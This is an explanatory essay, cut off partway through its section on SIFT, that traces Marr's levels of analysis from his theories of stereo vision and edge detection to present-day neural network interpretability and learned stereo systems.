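# Marr's levels of analysis, from computational vision to neural network interpretability

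## Marr's three levels and the terms of neural network interpretability

Marr's levels of analysis are a scheme for explaining systems that process information, such as brains, cash registers and computer programs. David Marr, a British neuroscientist, developed it in the 1970s to study vision. He held that fully understanding such a system requires knowing what it computes and why, what steps it follows to get from input to output, and how its physical parts carry out those steps. Researchers have since applied the scheme to artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI. These networks are unusual because researchers can inspect every part of them, which raises the question of what it takes to understand such a system.

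Neuroscientists can record from only some of a brain's neurons, and only for a limited number of stimuli. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that researchers can record the response of every neuron in an artificial network to as many inputs as they like, and recordings over millions of inputs are not unusual. Even so, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that people design only the process that trains a network, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

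In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), Marr describes meeting a version of this problem in his early work. In 1969 he had published a theory that the cerebellar cortex, a part of the brain with a very regular structure, was a memory for motor skills in which each of 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. Marr came to think that the theory, even if correct, did not show how to program a mechanical arm. It suggested that a versatile arm would at some point need a large, simple memory, but it gave no reason for this and did not specify what the memory should contain. He also remarked that someone who probes single elements inside an ordinary computer is unlikely to discern what any one of them is doing.

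### From four levels to three

The scheme began with four levels, which Marr and Poggio (1976) called "nearly independent" in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. Marr (1976) described each level in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, a working paper from three months later. The top level is the theory of the overall computation. The second is the algorithm, a definite procedure for carrying out the computation. The third consists of mechanisms such as adders, multipliers and memories, and the lowest is the hardware, that is, how transistors, neurons and synapses work.

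Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. Mathematicians can define the transform without saying how to calculate it. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the Fast Fourier Transform, a serial algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method that works on the whole image in parallel. The problem determines the computation, the hardware largely determines the mechanisms, and the algorithm depends on both the computation and the available mechanisms.

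By the time of *Vision* Marr had reduced the four levels to three, each with its own question.

| Level | Marr's question | In a cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | "What is the goal of the computation, why is it appropriate", and by what strategy can a system reach it? | Addition, because it suits the way people expect a bill to work |
| Algorithmic | "How can this computational theory be implemented?" Which representations, and which algorithm? | Decimal numerals, added from the right with carrying |
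| Implementational | "How can the representation and algorithm be realized physically?" | Gears, or wires and transistors |

The 1976 version of the scheme also included a level of mechanisms, which was later dropped. An adder belonged to that level and is hard to place among the remaining three, because it can be seen as either a step in an algorithm or a piece of machinery. This matters for neural networks, since many of the parts that people find in them are of roughly this kind. Neither of the scheme's inventors seems to have thought the exact number of levels essential. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, wrote that the three levels are "not hard and fast divisions", and that what matters is that an explanation covers the whole range.

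### The cash register

Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. The machine does addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so (3, 4) maps to 7. Addition has the same properties however the numbers are written. The order and grouping of the numbers don't affect the sum, adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged, and every number has an inverse that adds with it to give zero.

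But why should the register add the prices when it could multiply them? Marr's answer is about shopping. People expect a bill to follow four rules:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying the something.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total either.
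4. Anyone who buys an item and returns it for a refund ends up having spent nothing.

Each rule matches one of the properties of addition. Marr concluded that the four together define addition, which is therefore the appropriate operation for the task. He called the whole argument, the "what" along with the "why", the computational theory of the cash register. (He did not think that every problem has so clean a theory, and gave the name Type 1 to theories of problems that do and Type 2 to the rest.)

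The argument has a small mathematical gap. The four rules are the axioms of a commutative group, and operations other than addition satisfy them too. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root of the result would obey all four rules, but would charge about 1.26 for two items at 1 each. For prices in whole pence, the gap closes if shoppers also expect a one-penny item always to add a penny to the bill. This fits the original argument because it also concerns what shoppers want rather than how the machine works.

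The designer of a register must next choose a representation. Marr defined a representation as "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information", and he included the rules for applying the system. Applying a representation to a particular thing produces a description of that thing. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, which make explicit that the number is three tens and seven ones. In binary it is 100101, which makes explicit that it is 32 + 4 + 1. In Roman numerals it is XXXVII. Each representation makes some information explicit and other information harder to recover. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but harder to tell whether it is a power of two, while binary does the reverse. Multiplication is much harder in Roman numerals than in either of these systems.

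The algorithm depends on the choice of representation. With Arabic numerals, the register can use the method taught in school. To add 27 and 15, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, for a total of 42. A binary machine carries whenever a column's sum exceeds one. A given representation usually allows several algorithms. One may be faster, another may tolerate small errors in the data, and a third may do many operations at once.

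At the lowest level, the same algorithm can run on very different materials. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also describes a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. It plays noughts and crosses using a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose.

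### Why the coupling is loose

The levels constrain but do not determine one another. For example, hardware favours some algorithms over others. Marr noted that an ordinary computer has about as many connections as logic gates, whereas a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wiring is easy to make and can grow in three dimensions. Brains can therefore use parallel methods that would be clumsy on a conventional machine. Many algorithms still remain possible, and what the brain is computing cannot be inferred from this difference in wiring.

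Marr concluded from this that an explanation has to be at the right level for the thing it explains. The afterimage that people see after looking at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical machinery of the eye. So does the fact that a mixture of three primaries can match any colour, since people have three types of cone cell. The Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, needs more than a physical explanation. Part of the explanation must be a neural network with two stable states, but few people would accept one that left out the two equally plausible solid objects that the drawing could depict. Loose coupling also means that one level can change while another stays the same. When evidence from human perception counted against their first algorithm for stereo vision, Marr and Poggio replaced it and kept the computational theory.

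Marr and Poggio later described the balance between the levels differently. In the 1976 working paper, Marr called the top level the most neglected and also the most important. Poggio, writing the year after Marr's death, said Marr had stressed it because it was neglected, not because it mattered most. In *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, a preface to a Chinese translation of *Vision*, Poggio (2021) went further and doubted that the framework strictly applies to the brain. He argued that progress in understanding the brain needs models closely tied to the underlying circuitry. He doubted that the levels are independent but still accepted that a brain has to be explained at all of them.

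### Two readings of the top level

Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that Marr's three levels grew out of a paper on fly vision that Poggio had written with Werner Reichardt. The levels in that paper were cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the organism. In discussions in the spring of 1976, Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Poggio thinks Marr was right, but regrets that another theme of the fly paper, the need to study all levels at the same time, nearly disappeared.

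The fly example shows what the replacement adds. Reichardt and Poggio had found that the visual input to the fly's horizontal steering depends on two quantities, the angle at which a small moving patch appears in the visual field and the speed at which this angle changes. An equation in those two quantities describes the behaviour precisely but does not explain why steering this way helps the fly. The explanation depends on what flies chase. Marr explains that the parameters built into the system let the fly intercept another fly a few inches away, but would not let it intercept an elephant a hundred yards away.

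Many later writers nevertheless use "computational level" for the input-output function alone. For example, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description that each treats as decisive. It describes the computational level as what a system does, such as sorting a list of names, and treats all algorithms that compute the same function as equivalent at that level. In the paper's own five-level scheme, Marr's top level becomes the "behavioural" level, which restores the word that Marr had struck out. This narrower sense may be enough for the paper's purpose. The philosopher Frances Egan reaches a related position by a different argument. Shagrir and Bechtel report in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that, on her view, a computational theory specifies only a mathematical function, and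 the fact that the function's inputs stand for light intensities is just a gloss on the theory.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, object that this drops half of what Marr asked for. A computational theory in their sense must also explain why the function suits the environment in which the system works. They illustrate this with the neural integrator, a brainstem network that helps to hold the eyes in position by converting signals that encode eye velocity into signals that encode eye position. The "what" is mathematical integration, which sums a changing quantity over time. The "why" is that the distance an eye has moved is the integral of its velocity, so the network's operation mirrors a relation between the eye's own velocity and position.

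Marr's text supports them on the main point. *Vision* describes the top level as "what the device does and why", and calls the reason for choosing addition the other half of the explanation. The idea that the computation mirrors a structure in the world is more their own, and they concede that Marr never discusses it explicitly. They also think he was too optimistic in assuming that the relevant facts about the environment would be apparent to the investigator.

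For trained networks, the choice of reading affects how much work remains at the computational level. Anyone who can run a network on new inputs already has access to its input-output function. If the function alone were a computational theory, there would be little left to find at this level beyond a compact way of writing it down. Under Marr's fuller requirement, one would also have to explain what about images, or about language, makes this function a good one to compute.

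Bechtel and Shagrir also warn against confusing Marr's levels, which are kinds of analysis, with levels of organisation, on which a whole sits above its parts. This mistake is easy to make with networks. An account of a thousand neurons is not higher on Marr's scale than an account of a single neuron just because the group is bigger.

### Neural networks and the vocabulary of interpretability

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as turning negative totals into zero. The resulting number, called the neuron's activation, goes to neurons in the next layer. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed when someone uses the network.

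Training sets a network's weights automatically. It starts from roughly random values, measures how badly the network does on examples, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve a single quantity, the training objective. For a language model, this is typically how well it predicts the next piece of text. Sharkey and colleagues suggest thinking of the finished weights as implementing algorithms that no programmer wrote, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps.

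"Feature" has an older and a newer meaning. In computer vision before learned networks, a feature was a measurement that a person designed, such as a histogram of edge directions in a patch of an image. The hand-made edge detectors of the 1960s and 1970s were of the same kind. Marr described the style of Azriel Rosenfeld, a pioneer of the field, as running some new trick on images and looking at the result, and complained that nobody had yet formulated what such operators should do. In the newer meaning, a feature is a property of the input that a network has come to represent through training. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives "past tense", "character names" and "sentiment" as examples from language models.

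Such a feature may not correspond to a single neuron, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In*, an article that stated some of the field's central claims, identified features with directions in the space of activations. If a layer has three neurons, its activations at any moment are a point in three-dimensional space, and a feature might be the direction in which the first two activations rise together while the third stays constant. The article also claimed that weights connect features into circuits, and that researchers can study these circuits too. Definitions of a circuit vary. In *Sparse Transformer* it is a group of features that interact to produce a specific behaviour, while *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as the smallest part of the network's computational graph that is responsible for a given task.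 Sharkey and colleagues concede that features still lack a satisfying formal definition.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks in these terms. *Unboxing the Black Box* defines it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, which is a goal at Marr's middle level. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. One of their examples, like Marr's cash register, involves arithmetic. A small network learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person might have solved the task by simple carrying, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards.

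Breaking a network into parts is hard partly because it may store more features than it has neurons. This is the superposition hypothesis. A minimal case shows how it could work. Suppose a layer has room for a single number, *h*, and has to store two features whose values, *f*₁ and *f*₂, are never negative. It can store the difference:

*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

*h* is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. A readout that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero recovers *f*₁, and the same readout applied to −*h* recovers *f*₂. When both features are present, they interfere. If both have the value 1, *h* is zero, just as it is when neither is present. The scheme works well when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog" would be. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition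 in Neural Networks*, note that as two such features become rarer, a readout of this kind recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that these neurons also appear when features do not overlap but fail to line up with individual neurons.

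The most popular tool for separating the features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of entries from a large learned dictionary, and training pushes it to reconstruct the original closely while using few entries at a time. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate an entry and try to label it. The reconstructions lose a good deal of information. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with the output of a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model's predictions fell to the standard of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. A good score on the usual tests also does not prove that the dictionary has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders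 whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of these tests. Even an accurate dictionary describes only activations, which are the inputs and outputs of a mechanism. The mechanism itself lies in the weights and the rules that the neurons apply, and working out what it does takes further analysis.

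## What a computational theory of vision provides

Marr's best-known argument for starting at the computational level compares vision with flight. Trying to understand perception by studying only neurons, he wrote in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. The shape of a feather makes sense only with some knowledge of aerodynamics. Similarly, many cells in the retina fire more when light falls on a small round patch, and less when it falls on the ring around that patch. An anatomist can trace the wiring that produces this response, but the wiring does not explain why the response is useful for vision. Marr thought the explanation lay in the mathematics of finding changes in an image.

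Programmers had a related problem when they tried to find edges in photographs using operators, which were small calculations repeated at every point of an image. Texture produced many stray fragments, changes in lighting caused persistent trouble, and real edges faded out partway along. The programmers responded with ingenious new operators, but few of them compared one operator with another, and nobody tried to prove that any was the best possible. Such a proof would have required a statement of what the operator should compute, which Marr found missing. Marr also complained that researchers across artificial intelligence had come to treat a program that performed a task as a theory of the task. Often the only way to find out whether such a program could handle a new case was to run it.

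Edwin Land and John McCann's 1971 theory of colour gave Marr an idea of what was missing. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface and the lighting. Land and McCann noted that lighting usually changes gradually across a scene, while the reflectance of surfaces often changes sharply. A system that filters out the gradual changes should therefore be left with those caused by the surfaces. Marr later decided that this was wrong as an account of human colour vision, but he still admired the form of the argument, which derives a method from a fact about the world.

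### The matching problem in stereo vision

Marr's most complete argument of this form concerns depth from two eyes. The eyes view a scene from slightly different positions, so objects at different distances shift by different amounts between the two images. The brain can use this shift, called disparity, to estimate depth. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, divide the measurement into three steps: pick a location on a surface in one image, find the same location in the other image, and measure the difference between the two positions. Most of the difficulty is in the second step.

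Random-dot stereograms, which the vision researcher Béla Julesz devised in 1960, show how severe the difficulty can be. A computer makes the left image by filling a grid with black and white dots at random. The right image is a copy in which a square region in the middle has moved slightly to one side, with new random dots filling the gap. Each image alone looks like noise, but someone who views one with each eye sees a square floating in front of a background. The viewer has no shapes to recognise before matching the images, so disparity alone must be enough. Yet each dot in one image could match many dots in the other. Four dots in a row in each image allow 16 pairings, of which four are correct and 12 are "false targets".

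Nothing in the images themselves rules out the false targets. Marr and Poggio therefore turned to two facts about physical surfaces. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time. Matter is also cohesive, and the surfaces of objects are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Each fact yields a rule for matching:

- **Uniqueness.** Each item in an image has at most one disparity, because it marks something with a single position.
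- **Continuity.** Disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because the boundaries where depth jumps take up only a small part of an image.

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) added a compatibility rule: two items can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both. So in a random-dot stereogram, black dots match only black dots.

The uniqueness rule holds for marks on surfaces but not for raw points of brightness. In Marr and Poggio's example of a goldfish in a bowl, the light at one point of the image may come partly from the fish and partly from the glass, so that point has no single depth. A sharp change in brightness usually comes from one of them, or from a reflection, and so has a definite position. A stereo system should therefore extract edges, blobs and line endings from the images and then match those.

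For Marr, a complete theory needed both plausible rules and a proof that they are enough to pick out the correct match. *Vision* sketches such a proof for a white surface covered in black dots. If dots fill a fraction *ν* of the positions in each image, matches also fill a fraction *ν* at the correct disparity, because every dot lines up with its counterpart. At a wrong disparity, unrelated dots match only by chance, so matches fill only *ν*² of the positions. These fractions are 50% and 25% when half the positions are filled, and 5% and 0.25% when one in twenty is filled. Under the continuity rule, correct matches cluster at similar disparities, and under the uniqueness rule, only one such cluster can be right at each point. As long as each patch of surface is large enough for the two fractions to differ reliably, only the correct match satisfies both rules. According to Marr, the proof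 works for dot densities down to about 2%. It covers dotted surfaces whose depth changes slowly, and extends to ordinary scenes only if edges and blobs behave much as the dots do.

### From the constraints to an algorithm

Marr and Poggio turned the rules into a network with one node for every possible match. The node at (*x*, *y*, *d*) stands for the possibility that the mark at position (*x*, *y*) has disparity *d*. Its value is 1 if the match is still in play and 0 if it is not. The network starts with a 1 wherever two dots could match, false targets included, and then updates all its nodes again and again. The rule appears in the June 1976 memo version of *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*. In slightly simplified notation it is:

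*C*ₙ₊₁(*x*, *y*, *d*) = *σ*( *E* − *εI* + *C*₀(*x*, *y*, *d*) )

- *C*ₙ(*x*, *y*, *d*) is the node's value after *n* rounds, and *C*₀(*x*, *y*, *d*) is its starting value.
- *E* is the number of nodes with value 1 in the excitatory neighbourhood, a small disc of nodes around (*x*, *y*) that have the same disparity *d*.
- *I* is the number of nodes with value 1 in the inhibitory neighbourhood, which contains the nodes that pair either of the same two marks with something else.
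- *ε* is a constant that sets the strength of the inhibition.
- *σ* is a threshold function. It gives 1 if the total in the brackets reaches a threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise.

Continuity determines the excitatory connections. Neighbouring points on a surface usually have similar disparities, so nearby matches at the same disparity support each other. Uniqueness determines the inhibitory connections, which make matches compete if they lie on the same line of sight from either eye. Marr stressed in his 1976 working paper that this structure comes from the computational problem, not from facts about neurons or synapses.

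The rule can be followed by hand for a single row of dots. Suppose the left image has dots at positions 2, 3 and 5, and the right image has the same dots one place further left, at 1, 2 and 4. Disparity is the left position minus the right position, so the correct disparity is 1 for every dot. If the network is limited to disparities of 0, 1 and 2, five matches are possible. Each match receives support from matches of the same disparity whose left dots are up to two places away, and *ε* and *θ* are both set to 1. Each sum in the table is *E* − *εI* + *C*₀.

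| Match (left, right) | Disparity | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, off | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, on | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, on |
| 3, 2 (correct) | 1 | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, on | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, on | 2 − 0 + 1 = 3, on |
| 5, 4 (correct) | 1 | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, on | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, on | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, on |
| 2, 2 (false) | 0 | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, off | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, off | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, off |
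| 3, 1 (false) | 2 | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, off | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, off | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, off |

Uniqueness alone could not have picked out the correct pairing, because pairing 2 with 2 and 3 with 1 also uses each dot once. Continuity favours the correct matches, which all have disparity 1, over the false targets, which have disparities 0 and 2. The correct match between 2 and 1 drops out in the first round because two false targets inhibit it and only one neighbour supports it. It returns in the second round, once the false targets have gone, and nothing changes after that.

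The result also depends on the settings. If the dots at 5 and 4 are missing, the four remaining matches all switch off in the first round, all switch back on in the second, and keep alternating indefinitely. Halving *ε* stops the alternation. In *Analysis of a Cooperative Stereo Algorithm*, Marr, Palm and Poggio later derived the conditions under which a solution is stable in the full network.

The network in the published demonstration had seven layers, for disparities from −3 to +3, with *θ* set to 3, *ε* set to 2 and an excitatory disc five nodes across. Marr and Poggio gave it a random-dot stereogram with a density of 50%, and after 14 rounds it settled into the correct arrangement of stacked squares. The same settings worked at densities from 50% down to less than 10%, but sparse patterns took longer. To solve a stereogram with a density of 5%, Marr and Poggio let the threshold vary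 with the number of active nodes. Marr's working paper gives a lower limit of less than 5%. The network could also distinguish a circle from an octagon. In one stereogram, the two images agreed at the boundary of a square but less and less towards its centre. People see the centre shimmer, and the network was unstable there too.

None of these tests used photographs. Marr and Poggio wrote in 1976 that only the preprocessing, the extraction of edges and blobs, limited the algorithm's technical uses. In *Vision*, Marr acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that any algorithm of this family worked on natural images.

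The computational theory let Marr find faults in other people's algorithms without running them. For example, a 1975 network by P. Dev allowed only one surface in each direction outward from the viewer. But someone who looks into a shallow lake sees both the surface of the water and the bottom. The correct rule is that any particular mark lies on only one of them. Marr argued that every rival algorithm left out one of the constraints or implemented it wrongly, and he blamed the lack of a computational theory. His own survey includes a partial exception, Julesz's comparison of stereo matching to a set of magnetic needles joined by springs. Each needle can point in only one direction, which gives uniqueness, and the springs hold neighbouring needles together, which gives continuity. Julesz had arrived at both constraints without stating the theory, but the theory added a reason to expect the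 model to work.

### Where the constraints fail

Transparent surfaces are the standard difficulty. On a dirty window, neighbouring marks in the image may lie alternately on the glass and on a wall behind it, so disparity jumps back and forth. *The perception of stereoscopic transparency* (Akerstrom and Todd, 1988) quotes Marr, Palm and Poggio admitting that their algorithm, with the settings they used, usually fails on such input. Each mark still lies on one surface, so the uniqueness assumption can hold, but the continuity assumption fails.

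People can see surfaces of this kind, with some effort. Akerstrom and Todd showed stereograms of overlapping dotted planes to five observers, including themselves. All five could separate the planes in the easiest displays, but often needed many seconds. Opaque surfaces placed side by side were significantly easier. The task became harder when the planes were further apart in depth or the dots were denser, and easier when the planes differed in colour. The difficulty would be expected if matches at different depths inhibit one another, as they do in Marr and Poggio's network, but the observers' eventual success counts against that network as a model of human vision.

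Other evidence bears on the uniqueness constraint itself. *Seeing "ghost" planes in stereo vision* describes stereograms in which every point has several equally good matches. Viewers sometimes see a single opaque surface and sometimes several transparent ones, corresponding to all the possible matches. In *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited*, Månsson responds by forbidding multiple matches only where a one-to-one pairing exists locally. K. Prazdny had gone further in 1985 by removing the inhibition between different depths altogether. According to *The Computation of Stereo Disparity for Transparent and for Opaque Surfaces*, Prazdny's approach fails where features are sparse. The paper proposes a statistical method that prefers cohesive surfaces but still allows transparent ones.

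All these proposals are arguments about what a visual system may assume about surfaces, which is the kind of argument Marr wanted. They also show that the computational theory can be wrong, not just the algorithm.

### Edges

Marr and Ellen Hildreth developed a theory of how to find the edges that a stereo system matches. Marr gives a reason for each of its steps.

The program first blurs the image by averaging each point with its surroundings, using weights that follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. Brightness changes at many scales, and no single operator detects all the changes well. Blurring removes detail much smaller than the width of the curve, which lets the program detect changes at one scale at a time. A Gaussian is as compact as a function can be in space and spatial frequency together. Marr argued that this makes it the blur least likely to add changes that were not in the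 original image.

The next step applies the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives of brightness in the horizontal and vertical directions. Brightness changes fastest at an edge, so its first derivative peaks there and its second derivative passes through zero. For example, in a row of brightness values 2, 2, 3, 6, 9, 10, 10, the differences between neighbours are 0, 1, 3, 3, 1, 0, and the differences between those are 1, 2, 0, −2, −1. The zero falls at the middle of the edge. The Laplacian is the simplest derivative operator that treats all orientations alike, so the program does not have to handle each orientation separately, as it would with a derivative in one fixed direction.

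Finally, the program marks the zero crossings, the places where the filtered values change sign. This turns continuous values into separate items that later processes can match. Marr hoped that the conversion lost almost no information. B. F. Logan proved that zero crossings determine certain one-dimensional signals completely, apart from their overall scale. Marr conceded that the theorem did not quite cover two-dimensional images and his filter.

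In this theory, the blur and the Laplacian together form a single round filter whose centre and surrounding ring have opposite signs. Many retinal cells have receptive fields of this shape. Marr compared the filter's predicted responses to an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar with published recordings from such cells, and they agreed well in general form. The theory thus gives a reason for the shape of the receptive fields, as aerodynamics does for feathers in Marr's analogy, although some other task might favour the same shape. The theory also had practical uses. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision*, Shimon Ullman recalls that the popular operators of the time were fast but performed poorly on natural images, and that the popular Canny edge detector later used Marr and Hildreth's approach.

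### Objections from psychology and engineering

Marr granted in 1976 that the stereo theory might prove false as psychology, but thought it would still show the correct form for a theory. Evidence soon counted against the algorithm. Some people can fuse a stereogram when one image is 15% larger than the other, and fusion is easy even when one image is badly out of focus. Eye movements also seem important to people, though the network does not need them.

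The evidence that had originally suggested a cooperative network also turned out to be weak. In a 1967 experiment, Derek Fender and Julesz found that two images had to be within a third of a degree of each other to fuse, but that people could then keep them fused while the experimenters pulled them apart by up to about two degrees. Marr came to think this persistence probably reflected a memory for the finished depth map rather than the matching process.

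Marr and Poggio's second algorithm starts with heavily blurred copies of the images. These contain few zero crossings, spaced well apart, so a search over a limited range seldom finds a false target. The algorithm then uses the resulting rough depths to match sharper copies. When Eric Grimson ran it on a random-dot stereogram with 50% density, it mismatched fewer than 0.1% of the points. The mismatched points all lay at the borders of the central square, where the continuity assumption does not hold.

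The computational theory stayed the same when the algorithm changed, but experiments that compare two algorithms based on the same theory hardly test that theory. The "ghost" planes do test it, and they suggest that people sometimes drop the uniqueness constraint.

Marr's account of object shape fared worse in practice. He proposed that the visual system describes an object as a hierarchy of sticks, from the torso to the limbs and down to the fingers. Each stick's position is relative to the others, so the description does not depend on the viewpoint. This account offered an explanation for why some patients with damage to the right parietal lobe could recognise a water pail from the side but not from above. The pail's main axis is foreshortened from above, which makes its stick hard to recover. But in 2009 Ullman reported that another approach had dominated computer vision for the past decade,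 with impressive results. It described how objects can look in images rather than their three-dimensional structure. Ullman expected that vision would eventually need both kinds of description, but engineers had already made progress in recognition without describing three-dimensional structure, which Marr had treated as a central requirement.

Followers of the psychologist James J. Gibson make the more basic objection that Marr chose the wrong problem. Gibson held that as an observer moves through a world of surfaces, certain relations in the changing light stay constant and specify what those surfaces are like. He thought the brain's job was to pick up these relations, not to process images. On this view, working out depth from two still images is a rather artificial puzzle. Marr replied in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that Gibson had asked the right question, but that detecting constant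 relations is itself an information-processing problem, and a much harder one than Gibson supposed.

This answers the claim that vision needs no processing, but leaves open whether the processing should produce a description of surfaces and shapes. Marr did not think this was the goal of a housefly's vision, since a housefly lands when its view expands fast enough and probably has no representation of surfaces. For human vision, he relied on Elizabeth Warrington's reports of patients with damage to the left parietal lobe. Many of them could not name an object or say what it was for, but could convey that they had perceived its shape. This is good evidence that human vision can recover an object's shape without knowledge of its use, but it does not show that recovering shape is the main purpose of vision.

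### Stereo systems in 2025 and 2026

Engineers now train stereo systems on examples, which makes it possible to see how much of Marr's theory they still write in by hand. Wen, Trepte and colleagues (2025), in *FoundationStereo*, describe a system that the chip company NVIDIA trained mainly on a million computer-generated image pairs. It first computes learned features for both images. For each position in the left image and each candidate disparity, it then compares the left feature with the right feature that many places along the same row. The resulting table, known as a cost volume, has an entry for every combination of position and disparity, just as Marr and Poggio's network had a node for each. Learned filters adjust the entries using information from other positions and disparities. The system then calculates an initial disparity for each position:

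*d*₀ = Σ *d* · *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*d*) is the weight the system gives to disparity *d*, and the weights at each position add up to one. Further learned steps refine this estimate.

The formula builds in half of the uniqueness constraint. The candidate disparities at each position in the left image compete for weight, and the position ends up with a single value. However, two positions in the left image can still match the same position in the right image, which Marr and Poggio's second set of inhibitory connections discouraged. The formula can also blend two surfaces. If disparities of 10 and 20 have equal weight, the initial estimate is 15, where there may be no surface. The architecture has no hand-written rule for continuity, but its learned filters cover neighbouring positions, so they could come to favour smooth surfaces if that reduces errors in training.

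FoundationStereo also uses information that Marr's theory of stereo leaves out. It takes features from DepthAnythingV2, a network that estimates depth from a single photograph. These features help where the two images have little detail to match, as in the dark sound hole of a guitar. Julesz removed all such single-image cues from his stereograms to show that people can see depth without them.

This combination is common but not essential. According to *LiteMatch* (2026), most of the recent top methods on ETH3D, a standard stereo benchmark, combine a large single-image depth model with a cost volume and repeated refinement. LiteMatch itself achieved state-of-the-art results on ETH3D without the depth model, after pre-training on one synthetic dataset and fine-tuning on the benchmark. *WAFT-Stereo* (Wang and Deng, 2026) replaces the cost volume with warping, which shifts the features of one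 image by the current disparity estimate so that the system can compare them with the other image and correct the estimate. It ranked first on all the KITTI benchmark's measures and on one measure each for ETH3D and Middlebury, and ran 1.8 to 6.7 times as fast as its competitors. However, it takes its features from the depth model DepthAnythingV2, as *WAVE-Stereo* (2026) notes. WAVE-Stereo uses no outside depth model and attributes its better matching on transparent and shiny surfaces to warping. Such surfaces were difficult for Marr and Poggio's algorithm and still receive special attention.

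These systems keep the geometry of the stereo problem. A point in one image has its partner on the same row of the other, and the distance between them indicates depth. The systems' success shows that engineers can build an excellent stereo system without writing down a continuity rule, but the trained system may still use one. A learned filter that favours smooth changes in disparity would be a version of Marr and Poggio's excitatory connections. Someone would have to examine FoundationStereo's weights to find out whether it contains such a filter.

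## What vision researchers asked of learned systems

Until about 2012, most systems for recognising objects in photographs relied on hand-designed features. The designers' papers show that they justified some choices by facts about the world, as a computational theory in Marr's sense would, but made many others by testing several options and keeping the one that scored best. The field therefore gave up some computational theory when it switched to trained networks, but less than if the designers had justified every choice this way.

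In lecture slides, LeCun (2013), a pioneer of neural networks for vision, outlined the standard object-recognition system of 2006 to 2012. It computed features with a fixed procedure, such as SIFT, then grouped them without using labels. Only the last stage, a classifier, learned from labelled examples.

### SIFT

SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, matches points between two photographs of the same object or place. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes its four steps and gives reasons for each.

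The program first looks for points that it is likely to find again if the camera moves closer or further away. It blurs the image by two slightly different amounts and subtracts one result from the other. Lowe shows that this comes close to applying Marr and Hildreth's filter, with an extra factor of *σ*²:

*G*(*kσ*) − *G*(*σ*) ≈ (*k* − 1) *σ*²∇²*G*(*σ*)

Here *G*(*σ*) is a Gaussian of width *σ*, *k* is the ratio between the two widths, and ∇² is the Laplacian. The factor *σ*² makes the response independent of size. If an object appears twice as large, its brightness changes over twice the distance, so the second derivatives are a quarter as large. A filter twice as wide has a *σ*² four times as large, which cancels the difference. SIFT keeps the points where the response is higher than at all 26 neighbours in position and scale, or lower than at all of them, whereas Marr and Hildreth used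 the zero crossings.

SIFT then discards unstable points. Noise can shift a faint point, and a point on a straight edge can slide along it. In Lowe's example photograph, 536 of 832 points remain. In the third step, SIFT finds the most common direction of brightness change around each point. It takes all later measurements relative to this direction, so they stay the same if the picture is rotated.

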